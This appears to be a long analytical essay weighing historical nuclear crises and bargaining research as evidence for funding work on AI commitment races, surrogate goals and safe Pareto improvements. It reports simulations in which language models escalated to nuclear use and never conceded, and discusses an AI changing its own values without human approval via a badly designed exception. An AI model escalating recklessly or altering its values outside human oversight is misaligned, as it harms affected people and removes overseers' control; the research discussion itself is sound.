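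For the sake of argument, Reed also treats each of four close calls, including the incident on the submarine B-59, as a coin toss. That 50% is far higher than the 2% that even the alarmed reader in the previous section gave B-59. If the probabilities were much lower, the absence of war would need no special explanation.

Crisford agrees that many worlds might restore the shadow, but only if we compare ourselves just with observers at the same point in their history. Philosophers call the group we compare ourselves with a *reference class*. If the class also includes people who lived earlier, the chance of finding ourselves this late in history depends on how many worlds last this long, so survival is again evidence of a low rate. It is hard to see why one class should be the right one, or how to define "the same point in history" for another planet.

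Thomas's argument also relies on a disputed assumption, that we should match our beliefs to known chances in the usual way even when an event affects how many people exist. Suppose someone does not yet know which person they are, or whether the world contains 10 people or 100, but knows that exactly one person is called Jacob. Learning "I am Jacob" favours the smaller world by 10 to 1, because they had a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob in that world and a 1 in 100 chance in the larger one. Since a catastrophe changes the number of people, this kind of reasoning could change an estimate of its risk. Thomas thinks that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on something as strange as starting out not knowing who you are, but expects others to disagree.

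Some philosophers doubt that observers need a special method. *Antropocentric Bias* argues that the same reasoning applies to anything that has gone through an uncertain selection process, whether or not it can observe. On balance, the roulette example seems the most persuasive consideration, because it shows that ignoring survival can lead to much worse decisions. It favours ordinary updating, and therefore the ratio of 4.7 to 1.

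### Why a war with survivors matters

Even someone who rejects Thomas's argument should expect the shadow over nuclear war to be fairly weak. For 81 years, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war, not even in a small attack that would have left almost everyone alive. If a state had destroyed an enemy base with one nuclear weapon in 1973, billions of people would know about it today.

The experts in the Carnegie workshops mostly thought that a nuclear conflict could stay limited. In about two thirds of cases, by their estimates, the conflict was most likely to stop after the adversary's first nuclear use in the region, less likely to stop after American use, and least likely to reach an attack on a US state. However, Carnegie defined nuclear use broadly, including a test or demonstration outside a country's own territory.

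Suppose that 80% of possible nuclear wars would leave nearly everyone alive, and that the other 20% would leave 5% of people alive. On average, 81% of people would survive. With that figure, the formula gives a ratio of 4.1 to 1 in favour of the lower rate, close to the 4.7 to 1 from ordinary updating.

A defender of the shadow could reply that we should count only people able to ask about the risk. After a major war, survivors would have less time for such questions, and many universities and libraries would be gone. This would lower *s* for the largest wars but make little difference for smaller ones. The shadow is therefore a more serious problem for estimates of all-out war than for estimates of first use.

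### The share due to commitment

These rates cover nuclear use from any cause, including deliberate attacks, false alarms, accidents and commitments that leaders cannot escape. The share due to commitment is unknown and cannot be determined from a record of zero wars. If the total risk were 1% a year, rigid commitments would add 0.1 percentage points a year if they accounted for a tenth of it, and 0.5 if they accounted for half. Other commitments may reduce the total by deterring attacks.

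The Carnegie workshops could have tried to separate these effects. Participants in the North Korea workshop received a description of a 2022 law under which North Korea would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack threatened its leader's command of its forces. The law is a clear example of a commitment that could lead to nuclear war, but the organizers did not ask participants how much of the risk they thought came from it.

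## Finding evidence beyond the famous crises

Five famous crises cannot show how often commitments go wrong, and longer lists of interstate crises still omit the ones that commitments prevented. Researchers can find more cases by studying how people bargain over money, how unions and employers negotiate wages, and how AI models behave in simulated crises. They can judge this evidence by whether they can repeat the situation many times, whether they can control who is able to commit, and whether the situation resembles bargaining in which failure would be a disaster.

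### What bargaining theory predicts

The economist Vincent Crawford was the first to turn Schelling's idea into a formal model. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), two parties try to bind themselves to demands and then decide whether to back down. Backing down carries a random penalty, occasionally so high that it is impossible. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, summarizes the result that if a very high penalty is unlikely, every equilibrium includes some risk of disagreement. (In an equilibrium, neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy.) A bold demand is tempting because a party can usually back down from it. But if each party has an independent 10% chance of being unable to back down, both will be stuck 1% of the time.

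Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker conclusion in 2008. Miettinen (2022) explains their model in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, a chapter in a book edited by Karagözoğlu and Hyndman. In the model, each attempt to commit slightly reduces a party's payoff and may fail. Only aggressive commitments are then worth attempting, because a party that stays flexible would get a fair share anyway.

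A simplified version shows why. Two people can share $100. If neither commits, they split it equally. Each can try to commit to taking all of it, and each attempt works 80% of the time. If only one attempt works, the other person gets nothing. If both work, there is no deal and neither gets anything. The table gives one person's average payoff.

| | The other stays flexible | The other claims everything |
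|---|---|---|
| **Stay flexible** | $50 | $10 |
| **Claim everything** | $90 | $18 |

Each person does better by trying to claim everything, whatever the other does, as long as the attempt costs less than $8. But if both try, each gets $18 on average instead of $50. Each attempt works 80% of the time, so they fail to agree 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). More reliable commitments make this worse. If each attempt works 95% of the time, they fail to agree about 90% of the time.

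This result depends on breakdown being no worse than giving in, since both leave a person with nothing. If breakdown also cost each person more than $12.50, staying flexible would be the better reply to someone who claims everything, and the game would become a form of Chicken. Nuclear war is far worse than a bad settlement, so the model fits a wage dispute better than a nuclear crisis.

The risk of breakdown also depends on what each party can see. Miettinen describes later models in which one party observes the other's attempt to commit before deciding whether to make its own. The party that moves first then asks for less, so that the second has too much to lose by attempting a rival commitment. In the example above, the first person would demand just under $87.50, and the second would do slightly better by staying flexible. The second person needs to know the exact demand but not whether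 the commitment has worked. If the demand is even slightly unclear, the high risk of breakdown can return. This supports DiGiovanni's concern about AIs that bind their successors before either can verify what the other has done.

Efficient agreements remain possible, however, if commitments are free, permanent and certain to work. According to *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, when more than two parties bargain, commitments can always cause inefficiency if everyone has to agree, but not under majority rule. These models show that commitments can cause breakdown even among people who understand the game perfectly, but they add no cases to the five crises because they contain no observations.

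### What people do in the laboratory

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) point out in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that, despite all this theory, economists have run few experiments in which people can bind themselves before bargaining. In their own experiment, 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargained in pairs over 12 euros. One student proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Each student played 16 rounds, with a new partner every time.

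In the first of three versions, nobody could commit. In the second, the responder could irrevocably rule out any offer below a chosen amount. In the third, both students could commit at the same time, without seeing each other's choice.

| Who could commit | Predicted payoffs (proposer, responder) | Average payoffs by the last rounds | Agreement by the last rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12, 0 | about 5.9, 3.6 | The baseline |
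| Responder only | 2, 10 | about 5.7, 5.9 | 21 percentage points higher |
| Both | 2, 10 | about 6, 6 | 26 percentage points higher |

A selfish responder who can commit should demand 10 euros, because the proposer's best option is then to accept the other 2. No responder did this, and the average demand they committed to was about 6.4 euros. When both students could commit, almost all ended up demanding 5 or 6 euros, and incompatible commitments caused virtually no breakdowns in the late rounds.

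The game could also have produced the kind of clash that Kokotajlo describes, in which two AIs follow different standards of fairness. An equal split of the total gives each student 6 euros. But the proposer gets 2 euros even without a deal, so an equal split of the *gain* from agreeing gives the proposer 7 and the responder 5. If a proposer had committed to 7 and a responder to 6, they would together have demanded 13 euros when only 12 were available. In practice, the students settled on the simpler standard, an equal split of the total.

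The students needed practice to reach that result, though. When both students could commit, roughly a quarter to a third of pairs failed to agree in the first round, according to the trends Chlaß and Miettinen fitted to their data. Governments in a crisis are probably more like students in the first round than in the sixteenth, since they seldom face the same crisis twice. The experiment also did not test the 2008 model's main prediction, because the students' commitments always worked.

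People may also avoid binding themselves fully when they have the choice. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) let responders choose both a minimum offer and a penalty for accepting less. A responder who set a minimum of 6 and a penalty of 2 would still get 2 by accepting an offer of 4 and nothing by refusing it, so the commitment would not be fully credible. A penalty of 6 would make it credible, because accepting any offer below the minimum would then leave the responder worse off than refusing. Fewer than 40% of responders chose a large enough penalty, even though proposers were more likely to give way to those who did.

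Other experiments point in different directions:

- **Commitment under uncertainty.** One theory predicts that when people have private information about their costs, a commitment by one side makes agreement less likely. Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit?*, tested this and found that the effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for motives other than money.
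- **Commitment by a rising power.** In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), a declining power can accept an offer or fight before its rival grows stronger. There were fewer wars when the rising power could commit. A binding promise of this kind might have eased Moltke's fear of Russia's future strength before 1914.
- **Gradual escalation.** *Escalation Bargaining* compares Chicken with a similar game in which players can escalate before their final decision. Wasteful outcomes were significantly more frequent in the game with escalation, which the researchers' model of rational players did not predict.

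Together, the experiments suggest that the danger of commitments depends on what people commit to, what they know about each other and whether they have played before. They do not support a general rule that commitments cause breakdown. But the students stood to lose only a few euros, and most people would find it easier to be fair with 12 euros at stake than with a country's survival at stake.

### Strikes and lawsuits

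Wage negotiations have higher stakes than laboratory games and happen far more often than great-power crises. They can also involve real commitments. Schelling described union officials who expect management to offer $1.60 but convince their members that it could pay $2. The officials may then lose their positions if they accept less, which makes their demand more credible.

The University of Nottingham (2011) used experiments based on the game of Chicken to warn about strikes in Britain, where unions and the government were in talks over a planned public-sector walkout. The researchers argued that the emotional strain of long, escalating negotiations can lock both sides into mutual destruction. But their evidence came from the laboratory, so it does not show how often commitments lead to strikes.

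To find that out, researchers would need records of negotiations that ended quietly as well as those that ended in strikes. Even then, union leaders, like governments, may commit themselves mainly when they already expect a fight. It would be more convincing to compare similar unions that were legally required to announce their demands at different times.

Strikes may also happen because neither side knows how much the other would accept. Many economists have treated such private information as the main cause of failed bargaining. Similarly, a lawsuit may go to trial because each side knows something different about the strength of the case. Counting strikes or trials therefore does little to show how often commitments cause them.

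### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had AI language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games with 329 turns in total. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself.

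Both sides complete the same steps in every turn:

1. Assess the situation, the opponent and their own judgement.
2. Predict the opponent's next action.
3. Announce an intended action and choose a real one, which can be different.

The models choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gives each action a number from −95 to 1,000 but shows the models only its description. Both sides act at the same time. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory, and a lead of five points wins the game.

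Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of an accident, which replaced the chosen action with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the action was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games.

### What the 95% and 76% figures measure

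The figure of 95% appears twice in the paper, with different meanings.

| Share of games | What happened | Number of games |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | At least one side reached nuclear signalling (125 or higher) | 21 |
| 95% | Both sides reached nuclear signalling | 20 |
| 95% | The game reached "tactical nuclear use" (450 or higher) | 20 |
| 76% | The game reached "strategic nuclear threats" (850 or higher) | 16 |

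Signalling can be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Tactical use means a limited nuclear strike, such as one on a military target, and a strategic threat means threatening major cities. The two 95% figures are compatible. Neither side went beyond signalling in the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, so at most 20 games could have reached tactical use.

This explains why accounts of the study differ. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the first meaning in its headline but quotes Payne using the second. Its opening sentence refers to a third thing, threats of nuclear strikes. In his own summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne says that almost all games included battlefield nuclear weapons and that three quarters reached strategic threats.

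A model reached all-out nuclear war only three times, so none of these figures means that 95% of the games ended that way. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 there twice from lower actions. The figures therefore measure what happened in the games, including outcomes the models didn't choose.

The figure for tactical use may also be slightly too high. Two actions on the scale, at 850 and 950, are threats to attack cities, but both are above the 450 threshold for tactical use. Payne notes three cases in which a side threatened strategic attack but the threat lacked the full territorial effect it has after someone has used a nuclear weapon. If the count relies only on the scale values, it may include games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon.

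### What the games show about commitment

The models' announcements did not bind them, so these games cannot show what happens when AI systems make commitments they cannot undo. Testing that would require letting the models remove some of their own options. The games do show that opponents took a less escalatory action on the next turn after 77 of 285 explicit conditional threats (27%).

The deadlines come closest to lock-in, because a losing side could not recover after the last turn. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Across all the sides it played, it crossed the tactical threshold 17% of the time without a deadline and every time with one. This suggests a fixed end point can make a cautious model much more aggressive. But Payne imposed the deadlines, and the scenarios that had them also differed in other ways, so their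 effect is hard to isolate.

Payne also suggests that credible threats can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side found the other credible, and the game ended in seven turns. But GPT-5.2 also found its copy credible, and that game lasted all 40 turns. One self-play game per model is too few to establish a pattern. The side that Payne designated as the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models, but if both sides were equally likely to win, the aggressor would still win at least 10 about 41% of the time.

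No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. This is one of the study's most worrying results, but the rules encouraged it. Concessions tended to lose a side territory, which decided the winner, while the destruction of cities did not separately lower the score. For a game of Chicken, the penalty for a crash was far too small. Some of the instructions also encouraged nuclear use, and those for one scenario included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action".

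Payne had no human players to compare with the models. He cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In another 2024 study, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, several models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts. These results make it less likely that Payne's findings come only from the rules of his game, though models from different companies may behave alike because they are trained on much of the same text.

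### Why simulated crises are not independent of history

Payne loosely based the two states on the United States and the Soviet Union between 1958 and 1962. One leader is a young, Harvard-educated president who worries about looking weak after early foreign policy setbacks. The other is an unpredictable party leader from a humble background who wants equality with rival powers. A model trained on text about Kennedy and Khrushchev could easily recognize them in these descriptions.

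The models were also trained on books and articles about nuclear strategy, so their reasoning is not independent support for the theories in those books. Model output claiming that backing down would damage credibility may repeat Schelling's argument rather than result from play. Barbara Tuchman's book about 1914 may also have influenced later accounts of the Cuban missile crisis, and the models were trained on those accounts. A simulated crisis that resembles July 1914 may reflect the popularity of Tuchman's story.

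Payne gives three replies. Some historical detail is useful because it lets the models draw on relevant knowledge. Each model played both states, and its style stayed recognizable in both roles. Finally, the three models behaved very differently in the same setting, and some games reached all-out nuclear war within a few turns, unlike any Cold War crisis.

These are good reasons to think that the models were not just replaying 1962. But even though the models differed, history could still have influenced what they had in common, such as their refusal to make concessions. One way to check would be to keep the rules and payoffs but replace the nuclear powers with, for example, two companies dividing a market. If the models then made concessions, the nuclear setting probably explained much of their behaviour. If they still refused, the rules or the models' general habits would be a more likely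 explanation.

### How the sources compare

| Source | Repetition | Control over who commits | Likeness to high-stakes bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining theory | Unlimited, but with no observations | Complete | Depends on the assumed cost of breakdown |
| Laboratory experiments | Good: hundreds of people and many rounds | Good | Low: small sums and no lasting harm |
| Strikes and lawsuits | Potentially very good | Usually poor | Moderate: real losses, but rarely a catastrophe |
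| Payne's simulation | Moderate: 21 games, with only three models | None, because no one could make a binding commitment | The story is similar, but the payoffs are not |

Researchers could easily run thousands more simulated games, but this would mainly reduce the effect of chance. It would not make the models less dependent on the same history, or correct a scoring rule that rewards escalation. The 329 turns are also not independent, because what happens in one turn affects the next.

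### How to combine them without counting evidence twice

A short procedure can help to avoid the most common mistakes:

1. **State the claim.** Set aside any source that is really about something else. Evidence that models escalate, for example, may say little about binding commitments.
2. **Group sources by origin.** Treat a paper, its press release and its author's summary as one source. Note which groups depend on the same historical crises.
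3. **Give each group one likelihood ratio.** Judge it in light of the groups already counted, so that a simulation based on 1962 adds less if the Cuban crisis is already included.
4. **Allow for differences in setting.** If a group has a ratio of *r*, and there is a probability *t* that its setting is a fair guide to the one of interest, use *tr* + (1 − *t*). This assumes that if the setting is a poor guide, the finding tells us nothing either way.
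5. **Multiply the results.** Then leave out each group in turn to see how much the answer depends on it.

The next table applies this to the claim that high-stakes bargaining is much more likely to break down when both sides can commit. The numbers are invented, and they treat Payne's study as stronger evidence than it is, since its models could not make binding commitments.

| Group | Ratio in its own setting | Chance that the setting is a fair guide | Adjusted ratio |
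|---|---|---|---|
| Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment | 0.4 | 30% | 0.82 |
| The escalation experiments | 2 | 30% | 1.3 |
| Payne's simulation | 1.5 | 20% | 1.1 |

Together these give a ratio of about 1.17. Someone who thought the claim had a 20% chance of being true would raise that to only 23%. Suppose that person instead counted the escalation research twice, as a paper and a university announcement, and Payne's study three times, as a paper, a news item and a summary. The ratio would then be about 1.84 and the probability 32%, without any new evidence. Leaving out the escalation experiments would reduce the ratio to 0.90 and the probability to 18%, so whether the probability rises or falls depends on those experiments.

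## Deciding how much the crises should count in the case for AI work

Researchers who call for work on how AI systems commit and bargain seldom mention July 1914 or the Cuban missile crisis. Their argument depends on five claims:

1. Advanced AI systems will be able to make commitments that others can verify, for example by handing a negotiation to a successor whose instructions the other side can inspect.
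2. Rival systems with this ability will sometimes bind themselves to incompatible demands.
3. The resulting conflict could be catastrophic.
4. Early choices by AI systems or their developers could rule out ways of limiting the damage.
5. Research now can make such choices less likely.

Historical crises are mainly evidence about how often parties that can make binding commitments end up with incompatible demands. They provide little evidence about what AI systems will be able to do or whether present research would help.

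Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that AI systems gain this ability, a 20% chance that powerful systems then lock in incompatible demands, and a 20% chance that this causes a catastrophe. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%. Evidence from past crises could change the second figure, and perhaps the third, but not the first.

### How much the case relies on history

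The Center on Long-Term Risk argues mainly from theory. In 2019 the group suggested case studies of nuclear deterrence, ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets, but said it was unclear how informative they would be about advanced AI. It expected the case studies to be more relevant where people still took part in the decisions. It also noted that stronger commitments have often helped human societies, since enforceable contracts make it easier to trade with strangers.

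DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda includes plans to cite historical precedents and discuss how they differ from the AI case. The examples are single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and "counting coup", in which a warrior wins honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. Both are precedents for making conflict less destructive, so they are not evidence that commitments cause disasters.

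Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues directly from the crises by imagining an AI system in charge during the Cuban crisis, Petrov's false alarm and Able Archer. In 1962 almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes, and an AI trained on the doctrine of the day might have ordered them. During Able Archer, the American general Leonard Perroots advised against loading real warheads in response to Soviet preparations, when standard procedure would probably have called for at least a nuclear alert. The commentary concludes that AI should never have the power to start a nuclear war, although it accepts that a very good AI might also have chosen restraint.

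This counterfactual is hard to keep consistent, because a world with such an AI in 1962 would have differed in many other ways. The three cases also all involve a person who was more cautious than the doctrine, and someone could equally look for cases in which a leader was more reckless than the official plan. The commentary is about who should make a launch decision, so it supports a lesson about commitment only if handing over the decision also makes it impossible to take back.

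In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) draws a different lesson from 1962. He compares the AI race between the United States and China to the nuclear arms race, and competition between AI companies to the American mafia wars of the same period. He fears a crisis over Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced computer chips. China might try to take control of the island's chip industry if it concluded that waiting would increase the risk of an American cyberattack. He therefore calls for an arms control agreement on AI.

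That reasoning resembles Moltke's argument for fighting Russia before it grew stronger, so it is more about preventive war than a race to commit. Ferguson also compares the American lead in AI to the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, an analogy he calls "admittedly imperfect". The Soviets did not attack in those years, so the comparison is alarming only if American leaders are less restrained now than under President Truman, as Ferguson believes.

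### Is it enough that a catastrophe is possible?

Someone could accept every doubt about the crises and still think they justify the work. Engineers build containment structures around reactors without waiting for one to melt down. If rigid plans contributed at all to the First World War, experienced leaders can fall into this kind of trap, and it would be rash to assume that AI systems cannot. *The Commitment Races problem* also appeals to the stakes, but without the history, and in a note added in September 2020 Kokotajlo called the problem one of the most important things to think about.

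The possibility that commitments could cause a catastrophe is a good reason to take a first look at the problem, but it cannot settle how much to spend on it. A funder has to choose among many possible catastrophes, including engineered pandemics and accidental nuclear war, and knowing that each is possible is not enough to rank them. The historical crises add little to the case for possibility, because a simple game of Chicken already shows that two parties can commit themselves to a crash. A historical case would matter more to someone who accepts the game but doubts that real decision-makers ever behave that way, though for that person the dispute over what caused the war in 1914 is a serious difficulty.

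### Can the crises provide a rough rate?

A rough rate may be better than none. Forecasters often start with how frequently something has happened, then adjust for how the new case differs. As Graves replied to critics of his nuclear estimates, refusing to name a figure doesn't avoid the problem.

The counts described earlier allow a crude estimate of how often disputes lead to preemptive war. Reiter classified 3 of 67 wars as preemptive, and roughly one dispute in 29 became a war. Multiplying these fractions gives about one preemptive war for every 650 disputes. If powerful AI systems had ten comparable disputes a year, that rate would imply one such war every 65 years, while a thousand disputes a year would imply about three every two years.

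Nobody knows how many disputes there would be, so the estimate can support almost any level of concern. It also assumes that AI systems would be as careful as governments and as able to change their minds, whereas Kokotajlo argues that they might be able to bind themselves much more firmly. Preemptive wars are also only a rough proxy for wars caused by incompatible commitments. The rate is useful mainly for showing which unknown matters most. Here, learning the number of high-stakes disputes would help more than another careful study of 1914.

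### Does theory make the crises unnecessary?

The case for relying on theory is that AI systems may bargain in ways that governments never could. In DiGiovanni's general model, for example, one system's commitments can depend on another's. The general staffs of 1914 could not inspect one another's plans or prove how they would respond to each possible move. If the danger depends on these abilities, we can learn little about it from crises in which nobody had them.

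Theory also makes its assumptions explicit. DiGiovanni's model assumes two agents, fully credible commitments and no private information. A critic can relax one assumption at a time and see what changes. But a critic who wants to remove one cause of the July 1914 crisis has to guess how everything else would have turned out.

However, the model does not predict how often the AIs will end up in conflict, because DiGiovanni deliberately avoids assuming that they have accurate beliefs about each other or reach an equilibrium. That makes the model more realistic, but estimating how often demands will be incompatible requires evidence about how real agents behave. Past crises provide some, though experiments with AI systems that can bind themselves would be much closer to the case in question. On balance, theory explains the danger better than the crises do, but a funder cannot use it to estimate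 how likely the danger is.

### Would capable AIs solve the problem themselves?

The crises could even be misleading. European leaders in July 1914 had a few days to deal with a problem they poorly understood, whereas a superintelligent AI could study bargaining theory in advance and agree on safeguards. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* takes this view. It argues that distant superintelligences that bargain by simulating one another would be under little time pressure, since each could commit before simulating the other.

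The post also proposes a way to limit the harm if the two sides' demands overlap. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie, leaving 49% for the other. Each destroys anything the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so a two-point overlap destroys 6% of the pie.

The same rule works much less well for larger overlaps. If each side demands 50 + *e* percent, its final share *x* satisfies:

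***x* = (50 − *e*) − ½(50 + *e* − *x*)**

This gives *x* = 50 − 3*e*. If both sides demand 60%, as in DiGiovanni's example of incompatible commitments, each gets only 20% and the rest is lost. If both demand about 67%, neither gets anything. The proposal therefore depends on both sides making similar judgements about what the other will accept.

A commenter on the post suggested another defence, which is to refuse unfair offers some of the time. Suppose A thinks an equal split of 100 is fair and B demands 60. If A accepts only 80% of the time, B averages 48, less than the 50 it could have had by asking for an equal split. This removes the incentive to demand more. But if B sincerely believes 60 is fair, it may demand it anyway, and one negotiation in five will fail. That failure rate may be acceptable when haggling over money, but not when failure means war.

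The post's author gave the solution a 75% chance of working, then reported a flaw in it three days later. An agent might do better by yielding to any opponent that committed rigidly before learning that the agent would yield. But if agents adopt that exception, being rigid can be advantageous again, and so can racing to commit.

Even if a superintelligence could solve the problem, less capable AI systems, or people acting on their behalf, may make the first important commitments. DiGiovanni accepts that advanced AIs will probably use good safeguards by default, but thinks that earlier AIs or people might mistakenly rule those safeguards out. The case for work now is therefore strongest for the period before AI systems can reliably handle such problems.

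### When the evidence would change a decision

Suppose a funder starts with a 2% chance that AI commitments will cause a catastrophe, and the historical evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The odds rise from 1:49 to 1.5:49, so the probability becomes about 3%. Whether this changes the funder's decision depends on the probability at which the funder would act.

Suppose a research programme costs $10 million and would prevent one in a hundred of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. The funder values preventing a catastrophe at $40 billion. The threshold is the probability at which the expected benefit equals the cost:

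**threshold = cost ÷ (share prevented × value of preventing a catastrophe)**

The programme breaks even at a probability of $10 million ÷ (0.01 × $40 billion), or 2.5%. At 2%, its expected benefit is $8 million, which is less than its cost. At 3%, the benefit is $12 million, so the historical evidence changes the decision.

| Threshold for acting | Decision at 2% | Decision at 3% | Does the evidence matter? |
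|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Fund | Fund | No |
| 2.5% | Do not fund | Fund | Yes |
| 10% | Do not fund | Do not fund | No |

Someone thinking about human extinction might value prevention at far more than $40 billion. At $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the programme looks worthwhile with or without the evidence from the crises. But most funders have limited budgets and must compare projects. Raising the probability from 2% to 3% makes a project look about 50% more valuable, which could move it ahead of a close competitor but not one that is ten times better.

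A rise to 3% also gives the historical evidence generous weight. It applies a ratio of 1.5, the top of the range suggested earlier for July 1914, to the whole chance of catastrophe, although the evidence bears mainly on whether rival systems lock in incompatible demands. Applying the ratio only to the odds of such lock-in raises its probability from 20% to about 27%, and the chance of catastrophe to 2.7%. If there is only a 30% chance that crises between states are a fair guide to AI systems, the adjusted ratio is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7, or 1.15. The chance of catastrophe is then just over 2.2%, and the funder with a threshold of 2.5% should still say no.

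The assumption that research would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred matters far more. The threshold would be 25% if the true figure were one in a thousand, and 0.5% if it were one in twenty. A funder would therefore probably learn more by finding out whether the proposed remedies work than by trying to settle what the crises prove.

### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

The main remedy under study is the *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how parties bargain that leaves each better off whatever their original strategies were. One version is a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that draws threats away from what someone really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it the next year. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect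 threats* compares a surrogate goal to a honeypot, a decoy that attracts attackers.

In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to object to Alice burning $100 as much as to her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, but carrying out that threat would not hurt Bob.

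Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $500, leaving the market would cost him $300, and his agent gives in 60% of the time. The original threat costs Bob 0.6 × $300 + 0.4 × $500, or $380, on average. With the surrogate goal, he loses nothing when his agent refuses, so the average falls to $180. Alice wins the concession just as often and still spends $100 when she fails, so she has no reason to prefer either threat. DiGiovanni therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate.

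The parties could also simulate a war and honour the result. Suppose two parties dispute a territory worth 100 to each. A would win a war 60% of the time, and each would lose 30 by fighting. War would give A an average of 30 and B an average of 10. If they instead accept the result of a reliable simulation, the averages are 60 and 40. They do not have to agree on a fair division, which is a major advantage when their standards of fairness differ.

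These arrangements can still fail if Alice doubts that Bob's agent really cares about the surrogate. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann identifies private information as a key obstacle, because the two sides may not know how attractive each kind of threat is. The parties may also favour different safe Pareto improvements and end up bargaining over which to use.

Another problem is moral hazard. A party may demand more if it expects conflict to be less damaging, much as a driver may take more risks after buying insurance. An AI might demand 60% because it expects a safe Pareto improvement to limit the damage, but would have demanded only 50% had it known the other AI would not take part. If the arrangement then fails, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. DiGiovanni is studying which conditions would prevent this and whether the other side would insist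 on them.

### Why "do not commit early" may be the wrong lesson

A surrogate goal is itself a commitment, and it may need to come before the others. Suppose Bob first orders his agent to refuse every threat, because he knows he will soon redirect Alice's threats to burning money and would lose nothing by refusing. Alice would then waste $100 every time, so she has no reason to accept the surrogate and may go back to threatening Bob's business.

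If Bob adopts the surrogate goal first and lets his agent decide how to respond, the agent cares about the burned money and has a reason not to be stubborn. DiGiovanni therefore thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. An AI that followed the rule "do not commit early" might wait until it was too late for a surrogate goal to work.

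Forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval seems sensible but can have the same effect. DiGiovanni imagines a war between AIs that has killed everyone who could give approval, leaving the surviving AI unable to adopt a surrogate goal. An exception suggested in the agenda would let an AI adopt one when it cannot reach any humans, but a badly designed exception could give a misaligned AI an excuse to change its values. Developers would need to weigh that risk against a rather remote benefit.

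A better lesson might distinguish committing to a demand from committing to a way of limiting the harm if demands conflict. In 1914, for example, the powers might have agreed in advance to keep their armies behind their borders during negotiations. That would also have been an early commitment, but very different from a plan to seize Liège. The crises give some reason to delay rigid demands but little reason to delay such safeguards. Even so, it is too early to tell AI developers to adopt surrogate goals quickly, because the claim about timing depends on unsettled theoretical questions.

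### Why an important problem may not be urgent

A problem can be important without being urgent. To justify work on it now, a funder also needs reason to think that harmful choices may soon become hard to reverse, and that researchers today can do something about them.

Suppose $10 million spent today would reduce the risk by 1%, while the same money spent in five years would reduce it by 3%, because researchers would know more and have better AI assistants. Let *L* be the probability that harmful commitments will have become irreversible by then. Waiting reduces the risk by 3% × (1 − *L*) on average, so acting now is better only if *L* is above two thirds. If later work would be no more effective than present work, acting now is better whenever *L* is above zero.

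The historical crises provide almost no evidence about *L*, which depends on how soon AI systems will negotiate over important matters and how easily their developers can correct early mistakes. A funder could be convinced that commitments caused the First World War and still reasonably decide to wait.

DiGiovanni argues for starting now because early AIs or people may make crude commitments before they understand the alternatives. Part of the proposed work is also meant to prepare for later research by collecting well-defined questions and finding out which ones AI assistants can answer reliably. In April 2026, the agenda described models as mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements. Models have advanced quickly since then, which strengthens the case for waiting on some questions. But conceptual arguments are harder to check than code, so better models will not remove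 the need for people who can judge the answers.

The work is also less valuable if AIs will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements anyway. If 80% of AIs would adopt them without help and research raised this to 82%, the benefit would come only from the extra two percentage points. That benefit could still be very valuable if the stakes are high enough, but it is much smaller than the full value of safe Pareto improvements.

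### What tests on AI models can show

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat that should not worry anyone. They wanted the model to give in to threats to burn money exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary ones.

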